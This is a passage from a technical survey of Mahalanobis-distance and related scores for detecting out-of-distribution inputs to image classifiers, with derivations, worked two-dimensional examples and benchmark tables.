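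A softmax classifier's linear form does not require Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Suppose the feature is a single count z that follows a Poisson distribution, with mean 2 in one class and mean 6 in the other. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the ratio of the second class's probability to the first's, given z, is z log 3 − 4, which is linear in z, just as in a softmax classifier. Yet counts are never negative, so neither class is Gaussian, and the variances are 2 and 6, so the classes do not share a covariance. Logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax classifier, fits a linear function of this kind "without any distributional assumption", as *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) puts it.

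Real features also do not fit the Gaussian model. A Gaussian gives some probability to negative values, which ReLU features cannot take. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compared the lengths of real features with those the fitted Gaussians would produce, and found a mismatch that hurts detection.

As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues reported classification accuracy. They assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance and compared the result with the network's own answers:

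| Network and dataset | Softmax accuracy | Nearest-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.61% | 94.13% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.08% | 77.86% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.64% | 74.01% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 75.66% | 73.49% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 68.69% | 63.32% |

The figures are close enough to show that the class means are informative, but they are little evidence of whether the classes are Gaussian. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which the softmax lacks, cancels when one compares distances to different means, so it does not affect accuracy. If w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and the matching formula for b_c held exactly in a trained network, the two rules would give identical predictions. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100, their accuracies differ by more than three points, so the formulas hold only roughly there.

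### A two-dimensional example

Take two equally common classes with means (4, 0) and (−4, 0) and the shared covariance diag(4, 0.25). Features then have a standard deviation of 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second. The weight vectors are

w_1 = (4/4, 0/0.25) = (1, 0) and w_2 = (−1, 0)

If z_1 is the first coordinate, the logits are z_1 − 2 and −z_1 − 2, up to a constant shared by both classes. The second coordinate does not appear because the class means are equal in it.

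| Feature | Squared Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to nearest mean | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 99.97% |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 16 | 99.97% |
| (0, 0) | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| (20, 0) | 256 | 64 | almost 100% |

The feature (4, 2) is four standard deviations from its class mean along the second coordinate, so almost no training example would look like it. But the classifier is as confident there as at the class mean. The Euclidean distance from the mean is also small, because it ignores the spread.

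The midpoint (0, 0) is only two standard deviations from each mean, although its Euclidean distance to them is twice that of (4, 2) to its nearest mean. About 13.5% of Gaussian features in two dimensions are at least two standard deviations from their own mean. With a threshold of 5.99 on the squared Mahalanobis distance, which 95% of such features stay below, the detector accepts (0, 0) and rejects (4, 2). No threshold on Euclidean distance can do that, since it would have to accept the farther point and reject the nearer one.

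The classifier is most confident of all at (20, 0) because the gap between the logits keeps growing along that line, the effect that Hein and colleagues identified. Both distances flag the point as unusual.

### From training features to a detector

In its basic form, the method of Lee and colleagues computes the score in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and compute the class means μ_c.
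2. Compute the within-class covariance of the training features (the matrix Σ_W that vanishes under neural collapse) and use it as Σ.
3. For a new input x with feature z, compute the squared distance to every class mean and take the smallest, with a minus sign: M(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Under the Gaussian model, M(x) is twice the log density of the nearest class, plus a constant. Pooling the covariance over classes also helps when each class has few training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, and 500 feature vectors in 512 dimensions cannot vary in every direction around their mean, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse.

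Lee and colleagues then added two refinements. One of them slightly changes the image before scoring it:

x̂ = x + ε sign(∇_x M(x))

This moves each pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the detector then scores the changed image x̂. It requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass. The idea came from ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax and perturbs the image to raise the top probability. They had found that this raises the classifier's confidence more on ID images than on OOD images.

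The explanation appears to be different for the Mahalanobis score. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN house numbers as the OOD inputs. The perturbation moved the features of the house numbers further than those of the CIFAR-10 images. At small ε, this brought the house numbers closer to the class means, making detection harder. At larger ε, the step overshot and the average distance of the house numbers rose steeply. At ε = 0.01, that average was far above its original value, while the average for CIFAR-10 images was still below its own original value. The gain therefore depends on choosing a suitable ε, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found no gain for some other pairs of networks and datasets.

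The other refinement uses more layers. Lee and colleagues averaged each channel's output over the positions in the image at the end of every block of the network, then computed class means and a covariance matrix for each block. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). They fitted the weights α_ℓ using logistic regression to separate ID examples from negative examples, so the method requires negative examples.

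### The 2018 results

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN. They reported the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% acceptance of ID inputs, which the following table converts to FPR95:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
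| with input perturbation | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| with all layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| with both | 99.14% | 3.58% |

Without the refinements, the score beat the softmax baseline but not ODIN. Adding either refinement was enough to beat ODIN. The full detector also beat ODIN in every other pairing that Lee and colleagues tried, using ResNet and DenseNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. On ResNet with CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN scene photographs as OOD, its AUROC was 98.2%, compared with 85.6% for ODIN.

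For each pairing behind these numbers, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used for testing. The tuning images were separate from the test images, and ODIN was tuned with the same access to OOD data. Still, an engineer who already had 1,000 examples of what the detector would meet could train an ordinary classifier to recognize them.

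Lee and colleagues acknowledged that such examples may not exist, and repeated the tuning with adversarial images instead. They made these from ID images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The AUROC fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet against SVHN, and from 98.2% to 82.3% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet against LSUN, but it hardly fell for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated this kind of tuning with an implementation based on the original code, they got only 67.5% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet against SVHN.

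They also tuned the detector on one OOD dataset and tested it on another:

| ResNet trained on | Tuned on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC when tuned on the test set's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 87.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 58.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN | 43.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 90.9% | 98.4% |
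| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 98.4% | 98.2% |

With CIFAR-100, layer weights fitted to images of house numbers gave a detector that was worse than chance on LSUN. Weights fitted to Tiny ImageNet transferred much better, but an engineer could not have known in advance which tuning set to choose. The score from the last layer alone avoids this problem because it has no weights to fit, but it can perform poorly. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) used only that layer for a network trained on 500 ImageNet classes. They measured an AUROC of 59.2% against scene photographs, compared with 82.3% for the softmax baseline.

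Lee and colleagues also attacked their own detector. With full access to the network, the means and the covariance, they optimized images until the features lay close to a chosen class mean. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The detector separated them from CIFAR-10 images better than the competing methods did, and the input perturbation helped especially. The last-layer distance alone was unlikely to be reliable, because the attack had minimized it.

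### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the score works for the reason its derivation suggests, because they found the assumption of a shared covariance implausible. A softmax classifier classifies largely by the angle of the feature vector, so each class's features tend to stretch outward from the origin in their own direction. A single covariance matrix cannot fit clusters with such different orientations. In a handwritten-digit network with only two final features, they showed that the contours of the Mahalanobis distance matched the clusters badly, yet the same score worked well in networks with hundreds of features.

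They therefore looked at individual directions. Let u_i be the eigenvectors of Σ, also known as principal components, and λ_i the variance of the training features along each. The squared distance then splits into a sum:

d_c²(z) = Σ_i y_i² / λ_i, with y_i = u_i · (z − μ_c)

When each training feature vector is compared with its own class mean, y_i² averages λ_i, so each component adds exactly 1 to the squared distance on average, whether or not the classes are Gaussian. In a ResNet with 512-dimensional feature vectors, the average squared distance is therefore 512. The first nine components in Kamoi and Kobayashi's network held about 70% of the variance, but they contribute only 9 of those 512 units, less than 2%. A feature vector can have ordinary values in all nine and still have a very large distance because of the other 503.

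To find out which components matter for detection, they defined a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up only some of the terms. They used the last layer of the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, without the refinements, and tested against SVHN. The full distance had an AUROC of 93.92%. Components 1–9 alone gave 88.09%, slightly below the 89.33% of plain Euclidean distance. Components 10–512 alone gave 94.05%, so dropping the nine directions in which the training features vary most did not reduce the AUROC.

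In a separate experiment, Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how useful the remaining components are for classification. They computed the principal components of all training features together, without first subtracting the class means, so that differences between classes count as variance too. Logistic regression on the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as on all 512. Components 10–512 were almost useless for classification, with an accuracy of 20.5%, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. But a distance based on those same components, measured from the global mean, matched the full score, with an AUROC of 93.94%.

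Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine arbitrary, but it matches the largest number of dimensions that ten class means can span. Because the class means are subtracted, the leading components are the directions in which images of the same class differ most, which need not be the directions that separate classes. The 94.05% result therefore shows that directions with little within-class variance are enough for detection, and the classification experiment shows that such directions can contain almost no class information.

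### One Gaussian without classes

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether a detector can do without the class clusters. They used the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all training features and measures the distance from the global mean μ_G. Its AUROC was 93.92%, equal to that of the class-based score to two decimal places. With the input perturbation and all layers, it reached 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the class-based score. Across 18 pairings of networks and datasets, each with matching tuning data, the AUROCs of the two versions differed by at most 0.8 points.

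Some algebra explains why they are so similar. The covariance Σ_0 of all features around the global mean is the sum of the covariance within classes and the covariance of the class means:

Σ_0 = Σ + B, with B = Σ_c β_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

If we rescale the feature space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis distance to a class mean becomes an ordinary Euclidean distance. With ten classes, the class means then differ from the global mean in at most nine dimensions. In the 503 directions perpendicular to these, every class mean coincides with the global mean and Σ_0 has the same variance as Σ, so these directions contribute the same amount to the distance from a class mean as to the distance from the global mean. Knowing where the clusters are can therefore affect only the contribution from the other nine.

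In the two-dimensional example, the difference between the classes adds 16 to the variance of the first coordinate, so the single Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(20, 0.25).

| Feature | Squared distance to nearest class mean | Squared distance with a single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0.8 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 16.8 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (20, 0) | 64 | 20 |

The second coordinate adds 16 to the distance of (4, 2) in both columns. The versions differ in the empty region between the clusters, where the single Gaussian scores the midpoint as the most typical feature, so a detector based on it cannot flag an input for falling between known classes. This limitation made no measurable difference with CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

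In this setting, the Mahalanobis score worked through low-variance directions rather than class clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the features of the house-number images vary more than CIFAR-10 features along each component, even where the training features hardly vary. This is plausible, since nothing in ordinary training restricts how unfamiliar images vary in those directions. But the evidence from the last layer alone comes from one network and one far OOD set. The nine directions that separate the classes can still matter when unfamiliar images differ from the known classes only along them.

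Combining the Mahalanobis score with softmax confidence should help if the two use different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the weighted sum over layers and tuned the detector on SVHN. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this raised the AUROC of the marginal version from 89.4% to 96.4% on Tiny ImageNet and from 88.1% to 96.9% on LSUN. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it lowered the AUROC from 85.1% to 70.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 76.7% to 56.4% on LSUN. Even if the two signals are complementary, weights fitted on one kind of OOD input may not suit another.

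### Other networks and kinds of features

Dividing by the variance helps only if the low-variance directions carry more signal than noise, which depends on how the network was trained. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested networks trained by metric learning, which classify an image by its distance or similarity to a few labeled examples. With Omniglot characters as ID and EMNIST characters as OOD, the Mahalanobis distance from the global mean again did better than Euclidean distance for a small ordinary classifier, with an AUROC of 80.65% compared with 47.48%. For a prototypical network, which compares inputs with class averages during training, Euclidean distance did better, with 84.71% compared with 80.34% for Mahalanobis.

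Large pretrained networks also vary in which directions are most useful. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) used ImageNet as the ID dataset and computed the score while adding directions step by step, first from the highest variance down and then from the lowest variance up. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 21,000 classes, got its best FPR95 mainly from low-variance directions, much as Kamoi and Kobayashi would have predicted. Some other models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. Janiak and colleagues also found that a large average gap between ID and OOD inputs in many directions did not ensure a low FPR95, since the score also depends on how much individual inputs vary.

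Low-variance directions also matter in medical images. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the features of familiar images. They detected unfamiliar images from the reconstruction error, a vector with one entry per feature. For microscope images of cells, fewer than a third of the error's principal components held over 90% of its variance. Along each component, they divided the average squared error of OOD images by that of ID images. This ratio was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones.

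Scoring the errors by their Mahalanobis distance instead of their length raised the average AUROC from 81.56% to 86.01% across five test settings with cell images, chest X-rays and skin lesions. The method uses no class labels, so this gain cannot come from knowing where the classes cluster. The same is true of the marginal distance's gain over Euclidean distance.

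## Corrections to the Mahalanobis score

The finding that low-variance directions are enough for detection came from testing house numbers, a far OOD set, against CIFAR-10. With near OOD inputs, those directions can obscure the useful signal. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction for this case. Later detectors address the score's sensitivity to feature length and its use of only the smallest distance.

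### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Like Kamoi and Kobayashi, they split the squared distance into one term per eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD images were clearly farther from the class means on average than ID images, but in all the other directions the two groups were about equally far. The terms for those other directions still made up a large part of the squared distance, and the AUROC was only 75.0%.

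A simulation shows how this happens. It used two Gaussian classes in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The class means were at −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and at 0 in all others. The OOD points were centred at −3 and +3 in the first coordinate, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to their squared Mahalanobis distance. But the other 1,023 coordinates contribute an amount that varies from point to point with a standard deviation of about 45, for both ID and OOD points. The distances of the two groups therefore overlap, and the AUROC was 83.1%.

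The correction subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all training features without their labels, which is the marginal distance of Kamoi and Kobayashi:

R_c(z) = d_c²(z) − d_0²(z), with d_0²(z) = (z − μ_G)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (z − μ_G)

The score is −min_c R_c(z). Up to constants, it is twice the log of a likelihood ratio, the density of the best class divided by the density of this "background" Gaussian. If a feature is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes, it is about equally unusual under both densities, and the effect cancels in the ratio. The AUROC rose to 100% in the simulation and to 81.1% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

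As the previous section showed, d_c² and d_0² differ in at most C − 1 directions and cancel exactly in the rest. The relative score therefore depends on at most 99 directions for CIFAR-100 and 9 for CIFAR-10. This should help with near OOD inputs, which look much like the training images and differ mainly in what they depict. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the high-variance directions contain features that differ between classes and the rest contain features common to all inputs. When they dropped the highest-variance directions from the original score, its AUROC fell, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi had found no drop when they did the same on house numbers. The marginal distance alone, which had matched the class-based score on house numbers, was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 52.9%.

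The price is that the relative score discards any signal in the remaining directions. The two-dimensional example from the previous section makes this visible:

| Feature | Squared distance to nearest class mean | Squared distance with a single Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (20, 0) | 64 | 20 | 44 |

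The unusual feature (4, 2) gets the same relative distance as the class mean. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID features, the relative score accepts (4, 2) and rejects the midpoint (0, 0). The original score does the opposite.

The relative score is also closely related to softmax confidence. Suppose the classes are equally common and the background density is the mixture of the class Gaussians. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then C times the probability of the class, so the score ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian model's softmax confidence does. Using a single Gaussian as the background instead makes a difference mostly far from the data. At (20, 0), for example, the softmax is almost 100% confident, but the relative distance is large.

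### Where the subtraction helps

Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of near OOD input. Besides the CIFAR pairings, they used DNA fragments from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, and CLINC, a set of written requests in which some have an intent the classifier does not know. The table gives AUROCs:

| Network | ID and OOD data | Original | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
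| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Small convolutional network | Bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Bacteria | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |

The corrected score improves greatly on the original for the bacteria, but it improves on softmax confidence by at most 2.5 points. This small gain fits the close relation between the corrected score and softmax confidence.

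In the last two rows, the subtraction lowered the AUROC slightly. Both networks had learned from large datasets before Ren and colleagues fine-tuned them on the known classes. Before fine-tuning, the subtraction raised the AUROC on CLINC from 75.5% to 92.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, so the subtraction has little left to cancel. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, also found a lower AUROC for the relative score (97.1%) than for the original (98.0%) on a larger fine-tuned vision transformer, although the relative score was more robust to deliberately altered images.

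The relative score was also more stable during training. On the bacteria, the original score's AUROC fell from 66.2% after 50,000 training steps to 53.1% after 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then leveled off.

Both scores still assume that all classes share one covariance matrix. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, showed that the relative score is formally related to Bayesian nonparametric mixture models, which do not fix the number of clusters in advance. They used this relation to generalize the score, which improved detection, especially where classes differ in covariance and have few examples each. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts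 the covariance matrix, which improved both the original and the relative score on near-OOD inputs.

### Feature norms and the Gaussian model

The original score works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others that classify just as accurately. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 on NINCO of 31.3% for a ViT-B trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, but 58.2% for SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier. They traced the difference to the feature norms.

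If the features of a class really followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, they would usually have nearly equal lengths. Let λ_i be the variance along the i-th eigenvector of Σ and m_i the coordinate of the class mean along it. Then

E‖z‖² = ‖μ‖² + Σ_i λ_i

Var‖z‖² = Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4 m_i² λ_i)

and Chebyshev's inequality limits how often the squared length can be far from its average. Take 1,024 dimensions, as in SwinV2-B, with a variance of 1 in each and the mean at the origin. The squared length then averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the length is typically within 1 or 2 of 32. If a few directions hold most of the variance, lengths vary more. Müller and Hein therefore also simulated features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, and the simulated lengths varied little.

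The real lengths varied much more, both within classes and between class averages. The features also had heavy tails along individual directions, so extreme values were more common than in a Gaussian. The augreg ViT had neither problem.

The assumption of a shared covariance did not hold either. Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance in random directions, after rescaling by the shared covariance, and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT, or typical differences of about 51% and 22%. Such differences distort the distances used in the score. For example, if two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 4 along some direction, the pooled standard deviation is 2.9. A feature four standard deviations from the tighter class's mean, by that class's own spread, is then only 1.4 pooled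 standard deviations away.

As described in the section on clusters, OOD inputs with short features tended to escape detection on a Swin v2 network, where the detector accepted even the zero vector as in-distribution. Müller and Hein attribute this link between length and score to differences in average feature length between classes. The link also explains why the original score often misses images of a single color, which have short features because they activate the network only weakly. But natural OOD images do not always have short features. On many networks, NINCO images had longer features than ImageNet images.

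### Mahalanobis++

The remedy is to divide every feature by its norm:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The detector estimates the class means and shared covariance from the rescaled training features, and rescales each new feature before measuring its distance. Everything else stays the same, and there is nothing to tune.

Features scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but the scaling improved the Gaussian fit on most networks. On SwinV2-B, the measure of unequal class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the tails became lighter. The detector's mistakes on ID images also became more evenly spread across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected ones came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

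Müller and Hein tested the detector on 44 ImageNet networks with different designs, sizes and training methods. The table shows the FPR95 averaged over all networks and five OOD sets:

| Detector | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| ViM (logits combined with distance from a subspace) | 41.9% |
| Original Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Nearest neighbors | 48.9% |
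| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Energy score | 53.0% |
| ASH (prunes and rescales features) | 90.7% |

Mahalanobis++ beat the original score on 41 of the 44 networks and was the best of all the detectors on 30. One unusual network, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, accounts for more than one point of the 7.6-point average gain. Its FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. On SwinV2-B, the FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, about what the original score achieves on the augreg ViT.

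The change also fixed failures on very easy inputs. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise, and counted an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The original score failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images with captions. Mahalanobis++ failed none on any of the three models.

Two of the three networks that did not gain from normalization were augreg ViTs. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size model and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Their feature norms were already well behaved, so normalization had nothing to fix. The training recipe seems to matter more than the architecture here, because another ViT-B, fine-tuned from the same starting weights with a different learning rate and different augmentation, improved from 54.2% to 38.2%.

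The third network was a ResNet-50. Its average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%, and Müller and Hein give no specific reason for the increase. FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far sets. Normalization can also affect two networks with the same architecture differently. On Kim and Yoon's ResNet-50, it cut the average FPR95 over the same five test sets from 83.9% to 45.1%.

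The 44 networks also allow a comparison of the two corrections. The table splits the mean FPR95 into near and far sets, with the far figures worked out from the other two columns:

| Score | Near sets | Far sets | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | about 29% | 42.5% |
| Relative | 58.8% | about 30% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9% | about 23% | 34.9% |
| Relative, with normalized features | 53.3% | about 29% | 38.9% |

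Subtracting the background distance improved detection on near sets and slightly worsened it on far sets, as expected from a score that keeps only the directions separating the classes. With normalized features, the subtraction no longer helped on near sets and lowered performance on far sets by about six points.

Some networks may also need only partial normalization. Janiak and colleagues divide the feature vector z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, feature vectors of length 4 and 25 shrink to lengths 2 and 5. They chose β from the geometry of the ID features alone and typically got better results than with fixed normalization.

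### The variance of distances across classes

The scores so far use only the distance to the best-fitting class, but ID inputs also tend to be about equally far from all the others, as described earlier. MahaVar, the detector of Kim and Yoon, uses this pattern by adding the variance of the squared distances across classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

S(x) = −min_c d_c²(ẑ) + α Var_c[d_c²(ẑ)]

The number α sets the weight of the new term. Suppose an ID input has a squared distance of 1 to one class and 21 to each of nine others, so the variance of its ten squared distances is 36. An OOD input with one squared distance of 15 and nine of 20 has a variance of 2.25, so the new term widens the gap between their scores.

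The supporting theory starts from the relaxed form of neural collapse described earlier, with ID features within ε < K/2 of their class mean and the class means in an exact simplex, a distance K apart. Write an ID feature of class y as z = μ_y + Δ. Its squared Euclidean distances are

‖z − μ_y‖² = ‖Δ‖²

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖Δ‖² + K² + 2Δ · (μ_y − μ_c) for c ≠ y

The term ‖Δ‖² shifts all distances equally and drops out of the variance. If Δ = 0, one distance is 0 and the others are K², which gives a variance of V = (C − 1)K⁴/C². For other ID features, Kim and Yoon prove that

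(1 − γ)² V ≤ Var_c‖z − μ_c‖² ≤ (1 + γ)² V + 2ε²K²(C − 2)/C, with γ = ε/R

where R is the distance from each class mean to the global mean. With ten classes and ε = K/4, γ is about 0.37, so the variance is at least 39% of V.

### What the theory assumes about OOD inputs

These bounds concern only ID inputs. To compare them with OOD inputs, Kim and Yoon subtract the global mean from all features and scale them to length 1, then assume that the relaxed collapse holds for the result. They prove that an OOD feature ẑ has a lower variance than every ID feature if

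|cos(ẑ, μ_c)| < (R − ε)/√(C − 1) for every class c

The OOD feature must therefore be nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Since R is at most 1, its cosine with each mean must be below 1/3 for ten classes and below about 0.032 for ImageNet's 1,000, which puts the angle within 1.8° of a right angle. Even a random direction would almost certainly violate the ImageNet bound. In the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50, its cosine with any one class mean has a standard deviation of about 0.022, and the largest of 1,000 such cosines would usually be around 0.07.

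The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so OOD inputs that violate it may still have a low variance. But Kim and Yoon show that whenever the condition holds, the distance to the nearest class mean already ranks the two inputs correctly. The theorem therefore guarantees a higher variance for ID inputs only in cases where the distance alone is enough.

A second result is more informative about what the new term measures. With features of length 1 and class means in a simplex centred on the origin,

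Var_c‖ẑ − μ_c‖² = 4R²ρ/(C − 1)

where ρ is the share of the feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. This holds for any input. In this idealized setting, the variance does not measure closeness to a single class at all. A feature halfway between two class means, scaled to length 1, has ρ = 1, exactly like a feature that points straight at one of them. Only a component outside the span lowers the variance.

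If all ID features lay entirely within the span, no OOD input could have a higher variance than an ID input. Real networks can't be expected to meet this condition, so Kim and Yoon checked whether ρ was higher for ID inputs on average. They found that it was in all 22 combinations of network and dataset in which the features had at least as many dimensions as there were classes. The term can therefore help when an OOD feature is as close to a class mean as an ID feature is but lies partly outside the span. However, it cannot replace the nearest distance. On ImageNet, the variance alone had an average AUROC of 59.9%, compared with 80.8% for softmax confidence.

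The detector also departs from the theory by using Mahalanobis distances, for which Kim and Yoon state that a similar bound holds, and by not subtracting the global mean. Subtracting it made almost no difference on the two transformers they tested but lowered MahaVar's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 85.3%.

### MahaVar on OpenOOD v1.5

Kim and Yoon compared the three scores on the five ImageNet test sets and six test sets for each CIFAR dataset. Each cell gives the average AUROC and FPR95:

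| ID data and network | Original | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 66.54% / 83.86% | 87.05% / 45.11% | 88.24% / 41.27% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 87.08% / 56.31% | 88.29% / 48.26% | 89.49% / 44.50% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 87.10% / 48.42% | 87.90% / 48.90% | 88.20% / 48.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.12% / 66.50% | 90.80% / 49.64% | 91.12% / 45.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 66.85% / 90.68% | 82.75% / 70.33% | 83.80% / 68.03% |

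The variance term improved both averages in every row, but by much less than normalization did on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100. The two corrections overlap. Adding the variance term raised the average ImageNet AUROC from 80.2% to 86.8% without normalization, but by only 0.9 points with it.

The gain was smallest on ViT-B, whose 768 feature dimensions are too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes. Kim and Yoon therefore recommend the method for networks with at least roughly as many feature dimensions as classes. This rule is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from only three ImageNet networks, which also differ in design.

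Some large losses also do not show up in the averages. On CIFAR-10, the variance term cut the FPR95 from 28.7% to 8.9% for handwritten digits but raised it from 60.2% to 83.9% for house numbers. A nearest-neighbor detector had a higher average AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 91.8%.

Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar needs OOD examples to set α. Kim and Yoon used validation images from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR, and both datasets are also among the test sets. They chose α between 0.05 and 0.1 for the ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%, below the 92.3% obtained without the variance term.

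They also tried dividing the variance by the smallest distance, which removes α. On ResNet-50, this ratio did slightly better than the tuned score, with an AUROC of 88.4% and an FPR95 of 40.0%. They reported the ratio only for that network, and it could become unstable when the smallest distance is close to zero.

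## Scores from neighbours, subspaces and classifier weights

Mahalanobis scores summarize the training features with class means and a shared covariance matrix, and Müller and Hein found that this summary can fit real features badly. Several detectors still rely on clustering but don't assume the clusters are Gaussian. They compare a new feature with the stored training features, with the subspace those features occupy, or with the weights of the last layer.

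### Deep nearest neighbors

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their networks' features and rejected the hypothesis that they are Gaussian within each class. They proposed a detector that makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters:

1. Run the training images through the network, scale each feature to length 1 and store it.
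2. Scale the feature of a new input in the same way to get ẑ, and compute its Euclidean distance to every stored feature.
3. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest, r_k(ẑ), with a minus sign as the score.

For two features u and v scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the score depends only on angles.

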